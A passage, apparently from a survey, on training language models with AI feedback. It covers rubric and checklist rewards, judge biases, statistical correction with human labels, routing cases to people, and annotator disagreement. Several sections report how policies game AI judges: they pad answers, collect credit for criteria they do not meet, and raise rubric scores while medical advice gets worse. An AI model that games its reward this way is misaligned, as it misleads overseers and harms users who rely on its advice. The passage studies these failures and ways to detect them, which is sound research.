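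Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested this on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models wrote the criteria from reference answers, and a smaller one, GPT-4o mini, judged the outputs. For a question about treating a patient with dangerously acidic blood, one essential criterion was that the answer recommend about 150 units of bicarbonate in the first four hours. Another was that it use the standard formula, which gives 780 units, too much to administer at once.

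The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using either the weighted sum or a single score from 1 to 10 that the judge gave after reading the whole rubric. The single score worked better overall. Compared with a judge that rated answers without a rubric, it raised results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is the more independent evidence.

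A further experiment with 3,500 HealthBench prompts helps to explain the improvement:

| Information given to the judge | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that an AI model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that an AI model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

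A reference answer alone produced about two-thirds of the gain. Rubrics added another 4 points, and it hardly mattered whether people or a model wrote them, as long as the model had a good answer to work from. The weights also mattered little, and in another test the score was 37.2% with the importance labels and 38.8% without them. A single generic rubric for all prompts worked poorly because it missed what each question required.

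### Checklists for instructions

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, used a similar idea to make models follow detailed instructions. They wrote checklists for 130,000 real user requests without any human annotation:

1. Four small models answer the request, with varying success.
2. A model with 72 billion parameters lists the ways an answer could fail, as yes-or-no questions, and gives each a weight from 0 to 100.
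3. The same model scores two new answers on each question 25 times, and the researchers average the scores. Where a program can check the requirement exactly, such as whether the letter R appears three times, its result counts for half.
4. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question, and train on them with DPO.

The checklist scores thus become comparisons. Early on, the policy learned to describe an answer instead of writing it, so the researchers added to every checklist a question about whether the response addresses the request directly.

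The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two tests of instruction following.

| Training signal | IFEval (average) | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| AI judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Skywork, a reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| AI judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Feedback from the same judge made the policy worse without checklists and better with them, which is good evidence that the checklists caused the gain, though the judge with checklists also had help from programs. Checklists were the only signal that improved results on all five of the study's tests. The paper's title still overstates the findings, because Skywork did much better than checklists on the general questions in AlpacaEval, and specialized reward models were also better at predicting people's preferences.

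### Stronger rubrics and a new failure

Researchers made rubrics much larger and more demanding in 2026. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, published about 110,000 prompts with rubrics. Several AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, proposed criteria, and another step merged them. A model then compared two excellent answers and added criteria for what made an answer exceptional. These added criteria keep the reward useful for strong policies, which would otherwise meet every criterion. Rubrics for medicine and writing average more than 30 criteria.

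They used the rubrics twice with Qwen3-14B, first to select good answers for fine-tuning and then as rewards.

| Model | HealthBench | Arena-Hard V2 (chat) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before this training | 22.8 | 5.2 | 38.8 |
| After fine-tuning on selected answers | 44.4 | 34.9 | 45.8 |
| After fine-tuning and rubric rewards | 69.3 | 74.4 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5 | 67.2 | 72.5 | 85.7 |

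A fairly small open model scored higher than GPT-5 on medical conversations and chat but was far behind it in science. Better rubrics explain part of this result. When Li and colleagues kept the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* and replaced only the rubrics, the HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1.

*RubricArmor* (2026) reported that training on its AI-written rubrics raised a 3-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval by 56%. That was about 7% better than with the best competing rubrics. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the competing rubrics did better only before the test adjusted for length and style, so they had partly rewarded longer answers.

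Training on rubrics can also raise a model's score while making its advice worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts, with a weighted sum as the reward. The model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria that weren't used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria measure whether an answer gets the main decision right, such as by clearly sending the user to the emergency room. Answers became four times as long, and in one, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. An AI judge did the scoring, but two judges from different companies also preferred the original model's medical answers when they saw no criteria.

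The cause is that the reward adds up points across criteria, so a policy that does poorly on the essential criterion can make up for it with easy ones. A summary that repeats the mistake about a unanimous vote but mentions the detour and the day scores 1.9 out of 2.9, the same as one that gets the vote right and mentions neither. The researchers measured this incentive before any training by editing answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

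Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all its criteria. A group also fails if the answer makes a specified serious mistake, such as delaying urgent care. If the vote and the detour form a group, the summary with the false vote gets no credit for the detour, and its reward drops from 0.66 to 0.41. But a summary that gets the vote right and omits the detour also loses its credit for the vote.

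ProRubric raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the HealthBench score, but the untrained model still scored much higher, at 54.1. Part of the untrained model's lead came from cautious answers that left out most of what HealthBench requires. Letting the judge give one score for the whole list recovered nearly 40% of the loss, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' better results with a single score. Fine-tuning on good answers, without using the rubric as a reward, avoided the loss altogether.

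These results show that beating GPT-5 on HealthBench is weak evidence of better medical advice. They don't show that the RubricHub model gives bad advice, since Li and colleagues used a larger model and a different training procedure. The problem also depends on the task, as both judges preferred the policy trained on rubrics in dialogue and creative writing. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports another source of error, which is that the judges that check the criteria sometimes give credit for information that an answer doesn't contain.

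### Choosing which answers to compare

AI judgments are cheap, but comparing every possible pair of answers would still be expensive. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, studied which pairs are worth judging. Their starting point was UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI-judged answers to about 60,000 prompts. Their method works through the prompts in batches:

1. Thirty open models answer each prompt.
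2. A reward model predicts each answer's score and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. A selection rule picks two answers.
4. An AI judge rates both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average wins.
5. The reward model trains on the new comparisons before the next batch.

One new rule, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest plausible difference in quality, measured as the highest likely score of one answer minus the lowest likely score of the other. Suppose the predicted scores are 1.0 ± 0.2 for answer X, 0.8 ± 0.1 for Y and −0.5 ± 0.6 for Z. The largest plausible lead of X over Y is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. Its largest plausible lead over Z is 1.2 − (−1.1) = 2.3, the largest of any pair, so the judge is given X and Z. The other new rule, DRTS, draws random scores from the reward model's plausible range for each answer, and pairs an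 answer that comes out best with one that comes out worst.

The table gives the gain, in percentage points, from training the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set of pairs. The policy column shows the average gain across four tests, and the reward model column shows the gain on RewardBench 2.

| Pairs used for training | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 3.7 | 29.5 |
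| Random pairs | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be good | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| The most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large Qwen model's answer over a small one's, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

With the two new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better policies than 60,000 random or original pairs, but reward models still needed around 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the full original dataset. The experiments saved no computing time, because the researchers generated and scored all 30 answers for every prompt in advance. The method is most useful when judging answers is the main expense, as it would be with human experts.

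In the simulation by Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos discussed earlier, pairing items whose results were hard to predict was an efficient way to rank them. But for training a policy with DPO, closely matched pairs were worse than random ones. A policy seems to learn more when one answer is clearly better than the other than when two good answers differ only slightly.

In the last row of the table, the larger model's answer is assumed to be better, with no judgment of the answers themselves. This approach gave the best policy with DPO but a poor reward model, and it did much worse with two other training methods. Even so, according to Melikidze and colleagues, the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, both from 2025, were trained on such pairs, while Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 were trained on answers scored by AI judges.

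Research papers by company staff are weaker evidence of which methods companies use in their commercial products. Researchers at Google, Apple, Scale AI and the carmaker Li Auto developed several of the methods above, but a company may publish a method without using it in its own models.

### Written values and a model's reading of them

Supporters of AI feedback argue that it makes the aims of training visible. Bai and colleagues note that RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, and nobody can summarize their combined effect even when they are public. Anyone can read a list of 32 principles, object to one and propose another. Bai and colleagues also argue that developers can't avoid choosing some set of values, so it is better to write them down. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) adds that AI feedback could be used for harder tasks and more data than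 people can handle.

Critics reply that the policy learns only from a model's interpretation of the text. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that AI evaluators may miss nuances in what people value. If the evaluator is biased, models trained on its feedback may inherit and amplify the bias, and later rounds of training can make it harder to detect.

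The disagreement is about whether developers can predict what a model will learn from a text by reading it. Anthropic's experience with the preachy assistant supports the view that they can, since the researchers could see a problem, edit the principles and get better behavior. The medical experiments support the opposite view, because grouping the criteria without changing a word recovered about a third of the lost quality. The wording alone therefore did not determine what the policy learned. Developers could still have detected the problem before training by testing how the reward responded to edited answers, rather than by reading the rubric.

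Written criteria also lose some of their transparency at scale. RubricHub has more than 30 AI-written criteria per prompt, which adds up to over a million for medicine and writing alone. Anyone can look up why a particular answer scored well, which isn't possible with a human preference given without reasons. But no one can read the whole collection, so its overall effect is about as hard to summarize as that of human labels.

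People keep more control if they write the general principles, supply the reference answers and set tests that aren't used in training. Bai and colleagues chose their own principles informally and wanted a wider group of people to revise them. Lee and colleagues think carefully trained human experts should remain the standard in medicine, law and employment. In the medical experiments, the training score kept rising as the advice got worse, and criteria that physicians had written separately revealed the decline.

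## Checking AI feedback against human judgment

The physicians' criteria were a useful check because they had not been used in training. Developers can set up a similar check for other tasks by collecting a few hundred human judgments and keeping them out of training. These judgments show whether an AI judge is accurate enough to use, and can also help correct its verdicts.

### Testing a judge before training

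A test for a judge that compares answers could run as follows:

1. The policy writes pairs of answers to a few hundred prompts, drawn at random from those it will see in training.
2. Two people compare each pair without seeing the AI judge's verdict. Their agreement with each other shows how much agreement to expect from the judge.
3. The developers split the pairs into two halves. They use the first half to improve the judge's instructions and leave the second half alone until the instructions are final.
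4. The judge compares the pairs in the second half, seeing each pair in both orders.
5. The developers read the cases where the judge and the people disagree, and look for a pattern, such as mistakes that favor long answers.

Without the split in step 3, a judge looks better than it is, because its instructions already fit the test cases. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) notes that systems with AI judges rarely keep the two sets apart. Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests that an AI judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, but most decisions need many more.

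High agreement with people doesn't make raw AI scores safe to rely on. In Arawjo's simulations, statistical tests on raw scores too often found differences that didn't exist. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a very consistent judge has little random error, so even a small bias can produce a statistically significant difference. Suppose a judge agrees with people except in close cases, where it picks the longer answer. Over thousands of cases, a model that writes longer answers will appear clearly better. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, since it reinforces whatever the judge consistently favors.

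### Preferences for familiar, early and long answers

AI judges tend to favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, then each ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did, and all eight models showed this bias. It persisted with and without a rubric, and telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced it only slightly. The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

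The bias can extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models without letting any model judge its own answers. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. By this measure, the Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased, at 7.6 points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families is misleading, because it mixes bias with answer quality. That comparison made the Qwen judge look strongly biased (16 points) and the Yi judge unbiased, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. Familiar wording seems to explain part of the effect, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, word for word.

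Other experiments have found less of this bias. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favored their own families, but a Qwen judge scored its own family 2.8 points lower. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference, and *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern. Developers therefore need to measure the bias for their own judge and task. Using a judge from a different family than the policy is a sensible precaution.

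The order of the answers can have a larger effect. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. A judge that chose at random would change its verdict in only half of the pairs, so position must have decided many of the choices. Developers can show each pair in both orders and count a reversal as a tie. This removes the bias but discards the judge's verdict on every reversed pair. The models in this experiment date from 2024, and newer judges may be less affected by order.

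Length can even outweigh relevance. Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) in which long answers still got high scores after the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. Developers can test for this bias by padding good answers with irrelevant text and checking whether the score rises. The bias matters more in training than in a single evaluation because the policy can keep adding text, as it did in the medical experiment with RubricHub's criteria.

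### Policies that learn to please the judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a policy exploits a judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science prompts with rubrics, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They compared both judges with a reference panel of three leading models from different companies. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the stronger judge agreed on 92% of both.

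Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. The table shows the results.

| Judge used in training | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

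About two-thirds of the apparent new progress was false by the end of the medical run with the weak judge. In that run, the policy's score on HealthBench, which neither judge had influenced, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising when training ended.

The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. The council summaries can illustrate them:

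- The judge accepts part of a requirement. A criterion asks for the vote count and the bus detour, and the summary gives only the count.
- The judge fills in something the text doesn't state. A criterion asks for the reason for the closure, and the judge infers "repairs" from the word "close".
- The judge accepts something on the same topic. A criterion asks for the detour, and the summary mentions "traffic disruption".

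A policy can also satisfy the rubric as written and still get worse. The panel of three models compared the original model with the one given medical training using the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less concise (−2.91), less relevant (−1.10) and less accurate (−0.85).

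The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than every way an answer could mislead or ramble. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is a correlation, and no people settled the disagreement between the two kinds of judging. HealthBench can't settle it either, because it also scores answers against a list of criteria.

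### Shared blind spots and outside evidence

The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the stronger one, but the three kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better judge may therefore make fewer mistakes of the same kinds, and a second AI opinion is less independent than it seems. *CAREBench* found that weighting its judges by their reliability raised their agreement with people only from 0.50 to 0.55, where 0 is chance.

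The problem is worse when a model critiques its own work, since it may miss the same errors twice. Tayal and colleagues report that small models are especially prone to this. Having models debate doesn't reliably help, because models with the same biases tend to end up agreeing.

A critic with outside evidence avoids several of these faults. A test result doesn't depend on who wrote the code, how long it is or which answer comes first. A failing test can also reveal an error that the policy and the critic share. Search results and source documents can do the same for factual claims. A critic that has the news item can see that the vote was 7 to 4, even if it would otherwise have guessed wrong.

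The critic still has to interpret the evidence. Tayal and colleagues point out that a model may receive accurate tool output but misidentify the cause of a problem. For example, a program may crash on line 40 because line 12 stored the wrong value, and a critic that blames line 40 will give bad advice based on a correct error message. Tools also can't provide such evidence for most questions of tone or judgment.

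### Correcting AI verdicts with a human sample

When no outside check exists, a small human sample can correct a large set of AI verdicts. Suppose an AI judge compares a new model with an old one and favors the new model in 62% of 10,000 cases. On another 500 cases, drawn at random from the same source, both the AI and people give verdicts. The AI favors the new model in 60% of these and people in 54%, so the AI overstates the new model's success by 6 points. Subtracting this from the large result gives the corrected estimate:

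62% − (60% − 54%) = 56%

This method is called prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance, from which the 95% margin of error follows:

margin = 1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/N + (d − b²)/n )

Here p is the AI's rate in the large set (0.62), N is the size of that set (10,000), n is the number of shared cases (500), b is the AI's average error (0.06) and d is the share of the 500 cases on which the AI and people disagree. If d is 20%, the margin is 4.0 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 54% with a margin of 4.4 points, so the 10,000 AI verdicts add only as much precision as about 100 more human labels would. The raw AI result looks more precise, with a margin of about 1 point, but its range of 61% to 63% lies entirely above the corrected range of 52% to 60%.

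A tuned version of the method gives the AI less weight if it tracks people poorly:

estimate = human rate + λ · (AI rate in the large set − AI rate in the shared set)

This is the simple correction when λ is 1 and leaves out the AI's judgments when λ is 0. With 20% disagreement, the best λ is about 0.58 and the estimate is 55.2%. The next table gives the margins for other rates of disagreement, with the other numbers unchanged.

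| Disagreement | Squared correlation | Margin, simple correction | Margin, tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 2.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 20% | 0.36 | 4.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 30% | 0.15 | 4.9 points | 4.0 points |

With 30% disagreement, the simple correction is worse than ignoring the AI. A judge with a squared correlation of 0.36, just below Arawjo's recommended threshold of 0.4, saves some human work, while one at 0.15 saves very little.

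The method has also worked with small human samples in tests with known answers. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used it to rank models on three sets of exam-style questions, with correct labels for only 5% of the data. The method's confidence intervals contained the true value 89% to 95% of the time.

#### Correcting the training signal

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to DPO. They compute the usual loss on a large set of AI-labeled pairs, then estimate the AI's bias on a smaller set with both kinds of label:

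corrected loss = loss on AI-labeled pairs − average of (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

If the AI and the person agree on a pair, the two losses in the brackets cancel, so only disagreements change the result. If the AI is biased toward long answers, it will have chosen the longer answer in many of the disagreements, and the correction pushes the policy back toward shorter ones. If the two sets of answers came from different models, each human-labeled pair also gets a weight that reflects how likely it would be in the AI-labeled set.

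Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. The limit has three parts, which depend on the number of AI labels, the human labels and the accuracy of the weights. The second part depends only on the rate of disagreement divided by the number of human labels, so halving the disagreement reduces it as much as doubling the human labels. Because this part shrinks with the fourth root of that ratio, halving it takes 16 times as many human labels, or 4 times as many under stronger assumptions. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices.

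In experiments on film reviews, summaries and dialogue, the judges were deliberately biased and agreed with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time. With target labels for 20% of the data, the corrected methods performed almost as well as training entirely on clean labels. The target labels came from AI models standing in for people, so the experiments are better evidence for the mathematics than for how well the methods would work with real annotators.

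### Routing cases to people or AI

People who judge a random sample spend much of their time on cases the AI would have judged correctly. Routing sends people the cases where their judgment should help most and leaves the rest to AI. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda, Wang and colleagues developed a router that does this for pairwise comparisons. Pyatkin, a coauthor, presented the approach in a talk, *The Limits of Preferences*, as a way to balance performance and efficiency.

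Later methods differ mainly in how they choose which cases to send to people. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find comparisons that the AI probably mislabeled, and sends those to people. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to divide cases among a fast language model, a slower reasoning model and human experts. It sets the two cutoffs so that the labeling error stays, with high probability, below a limit chosen in advance. This reduced annotation costs by 78.5% on standard benchmarks. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies routing to two AI systems, using a reward model for most outputs and a judge that needs more computation for the doubtful ones.

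Uncertainty is an imperfect guide, because a model can be confident and wrong. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, instead estimate how wrong each AI label is likely to be:

expected error = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

A small model predicts that the first response is preferred with probability p, and three larger models predict this with average probability μ. If the small model is undecided about one pair (p = 0.5), its expected error is 0.25 whatever the larger models predict. For another pair, the small model is confident (p = 0.9) but the larger models disagree (μ = 0.3), so its expected error is 0.57. The second pair should go to a person first, but a router based on the small model's uncertainty would send the first pair instead.

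Ding and colleagues tested this by revealing the true labels for 20% of comparisons and using the small model's labels for the rest. They then trained policies on these labels and measured how well the policies predicted new preferences. This approach recovered 75% to 86% of the difference between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone, while revealing the true labels for the most uncertain pairs recovered 40% to 49%. However, its lead over the best competing method was only 0.3 to 0.5 points, and the preferences came from simulated people. In a test with 13 human raters, the policy's answers ranked about as highly as those of a policy trained entirely on true labels.

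A router that relies on AI models to choose which cases people review can miss errors that all the models share. If every model confidently prefers a false summary, the router won't send that case to a person. Developers should therefore have people review a small random sample as well. They also need a random sample to correct for the AI judge's errors, because the cases a router selects are unusually difficult and would exaggerate the judge's error rate.

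### Signs of failure during training

A judge that passes the first test can still fail later, because the policy's outputs change. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a simple monitoring routine in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the policy every 20 steps, on prompts unlike those in training. The routine tracks the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, and the share of criteria credited by the training judge that the stronger judge rejects. It also tracks the training reward, to check that a remedy isn't just slowing learning.

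Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's own score kept rising almost to the end. But this signal can't reveal a bad rubric. With the stronger judge, the difference shrank until training ended, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

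| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The training judge's score rises but an independent score doesn't | The policy is exploiting the judge's mistakes | Go back to the saved version with the best independent score and use a more accurate judge |
| Other judges reject more of the credited criteria | Criteria are vague or combine several requirements | Split them and require explicit statements |
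| The rubric score rises but people prefer earlier answers | The rubric leaves out something important | Add criteria for errors, padding and irrelevant content |
| Answers get longer without getting better | The judge or rubric rewards length | Compare answers of similar length or penalize extra text |
| More verdicts change when the order is swapped | The answers have become too similar for the judge | Count reversals as ties and send some of the pairs to people |
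| The judge disagrees more often with new human labels | The outputs no longer resemble those in the first test | Estimate the correction again and update the judge with new critiques |

Some remedies make exploitation harder from the start. *Rubric Dropout* removes some criteria at random at each step, so the policy can't keep optimizing for the same list. *RubricArmor* repairs faulty criteria before training begins, and presents the two approaches as complementary.

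Developers can also test whether their monitoring works. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant a known bias in a judge and train a policy with that judge. Because they know what the policy will exploit, they can identify when the exploitation begins and check whether an AI agent that reads the training logs detects it.

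### Whether human labels are a good enough standard

People may be too inconsistent to serve as the standard for AI feedback. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two researchers compared 400 pairs of answers and agreed on only 66.5% of them, even after the team had excluded a third annotator for poor quality. Xu, Ye and colleagues, in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call reversed preferences "ubiquitous" in human feedback and propose a version of DPO that tolerates them.

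Inconsistency in human labels limits how closely any judge can match people, but it does less harm than a consistent bias. If people truly prefer the new model in 56% of cases but record the wrong answer at random 10% of the time, the measured rate is 54.8%. Random mistakes make the lead look smaller but can't turn it into a loss, whereas a judge that favors long answers can make the worse model win.

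Human inconsistency also doesn't explain all of the disagreement between AI and people. On the pairs where both of Awuni's annotators agreed, the panel of AI judges matched them only 57.1% of the time. Always guessing the most common verdict would have matched them 42.1% of the time.

The objection is stronger when people share a bias or can't see the error. Users who enjoy flattery would "correct" an honest AI judge in the wrong direction, and the reviewers in OpenAI's CriticGPT project missed bugs that the model found. For factual questions, developers should therefore check AI feedback against a source, a test or an expert with enough time, and examine disagreements before assuming the AI is wrong. For questions of taste or values, there may be no error to find. Pyatkin argues that annotators often differ because they hold different views, and when they do, a single corrected average hides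 a real disagreement.

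## Handling disagreement among the people who give feedback

How much of a disagreement developers can see depends on the feedback format. Suppose 100 high school students judge two chatbot answers about paying for college. Answer A is brief, while answer B also explains Pell Grants, which the US government gives to students from low-income families. Sixty students don't qualify for the grant and prefer A by 1 unit of benefit. The other 40 need it and prefer B by 3 units. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes this situation, but the numbers here are invented.

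Suppose 60 students prefer response A by 1 point each and 40 prefer response B by 3 points each. A majority vote picks A, but average benefit picks B, because A's average advantage is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. A written critique such as "I can't go to college without a grant" can explain the split, which neither result does. It also suggests a compromise, since one sentence about grants might satisfy the 40 students without bothering the other 60.

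| What developers keep | Result | What they can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's choice | A | That 40 students chose B |
| All comparisons, pooled | A, by 60 to 40 | How strongly each side feels |
| The average rating | B, by 0.6 | That the students disagree |
| Every rating | 60 weak preferences for A, 40 strong ones for B | Why |
| Corrections | Some students delete the part about grants and others add it | How much the change matters to them |
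| Critiques | "I can't go to college without a grant" | How strongly people feel, unless they mention it |

The ratings rows assume that a point means the same to every student. Pooled comparisons are ambiguous in another way, because the students' choices might also split 60 to 40 if all 100 had the same tastes and found the answers almost equally good.

### Pooled comparisons as a vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. This rule gives the same result as a majority vote when there are two answers, but may not when there are three.

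Suppose answer C explains Pell Grants at great length. The 60 students rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40 students rank them B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both B and C head-to-head, but B gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that students prefer A to B only 42% of the time. Adding C changed the winner from A to B, although no student's opinion of A or B had changed.

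Borda counts also give annotators a reason to lie. If the 60 students claimed to prefer C to B, the average win rates would be 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, and A would win.

In effect, the rule replaces each person's benefit from an answer with its percentile among all the answers, so it tends to underweight very strong preferences, such as those of students who need a grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can also help, because catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. Fitting a model to ratings with squared error can recover it if the ratings measure benefit. Comparisons still rank answers by average benefit when opinions vary in the same way about every answer, so the problem arises mainly when some answers are more divisive than others.

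The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between random pairs from a fixed list of answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model has a vast range of possible outputs and changes during training. The Borda count therefore describes RLHF in practice only approximately.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

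The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of rewards for each answer. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that people prefer A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. Training minimizes −log P for the recorded choices. A second version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced reward levels. In both, the spread represents differences between judges or their instructions, so it doesn't disappear as the data grows.

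Developers can use the spread to avoid divisive answers. Suppose one answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The first has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is −2.7 and the second's is 0.3, so a cautious developer would choose the second.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data from Anthropic in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both sets of judgments scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The version with reward levels did so for 32% when they used its average reward and 13% when they used its 1st percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. Predicting a distribution therefore helped only when combined with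 the cautious rule of using the 1st percentile. The disagreement in this data was unusually clear-cut because the annotators had followed two different sets of instructions.

The mean-and-variance method works less well on ordinary disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators per pair. It measured how well each model identified pairs that strongly divided people, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Standard models scored slightly below chance. The original mean-and-variance method scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but its accuracy at predicting preferences fell to 53% and 57%, about 10 points below the standard models. A version that also learned from ties and from the strength of each preference restored the accuracy and scored 0.62 and 0.58. A model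 that predicted the full distribution of ratings in HelpSteer2 scored highest, at 0.65.

Disagreement is hard to handle partly because a reward model's input includes the answers but no information about the people judging them. In an analysis of HelpSteer3, *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* used a simple model to predict disagreement from the text of the two responses. The model explained about 10% of the variation in disagreement overall and only 1.5% for code.

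### How often people disagree, and why

Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found that researchers often assumed preferences to be stable, universal and objective. Later datasets make that assumption hard to defend. *Diverging Preferences* found that annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's 12,000, not counting cases where everyone was nearly indifferent. The HelpSteer2 figure includes pairs that the dataset's creators had removed because annotators disagreed too much.

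The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs to find the causes. One pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
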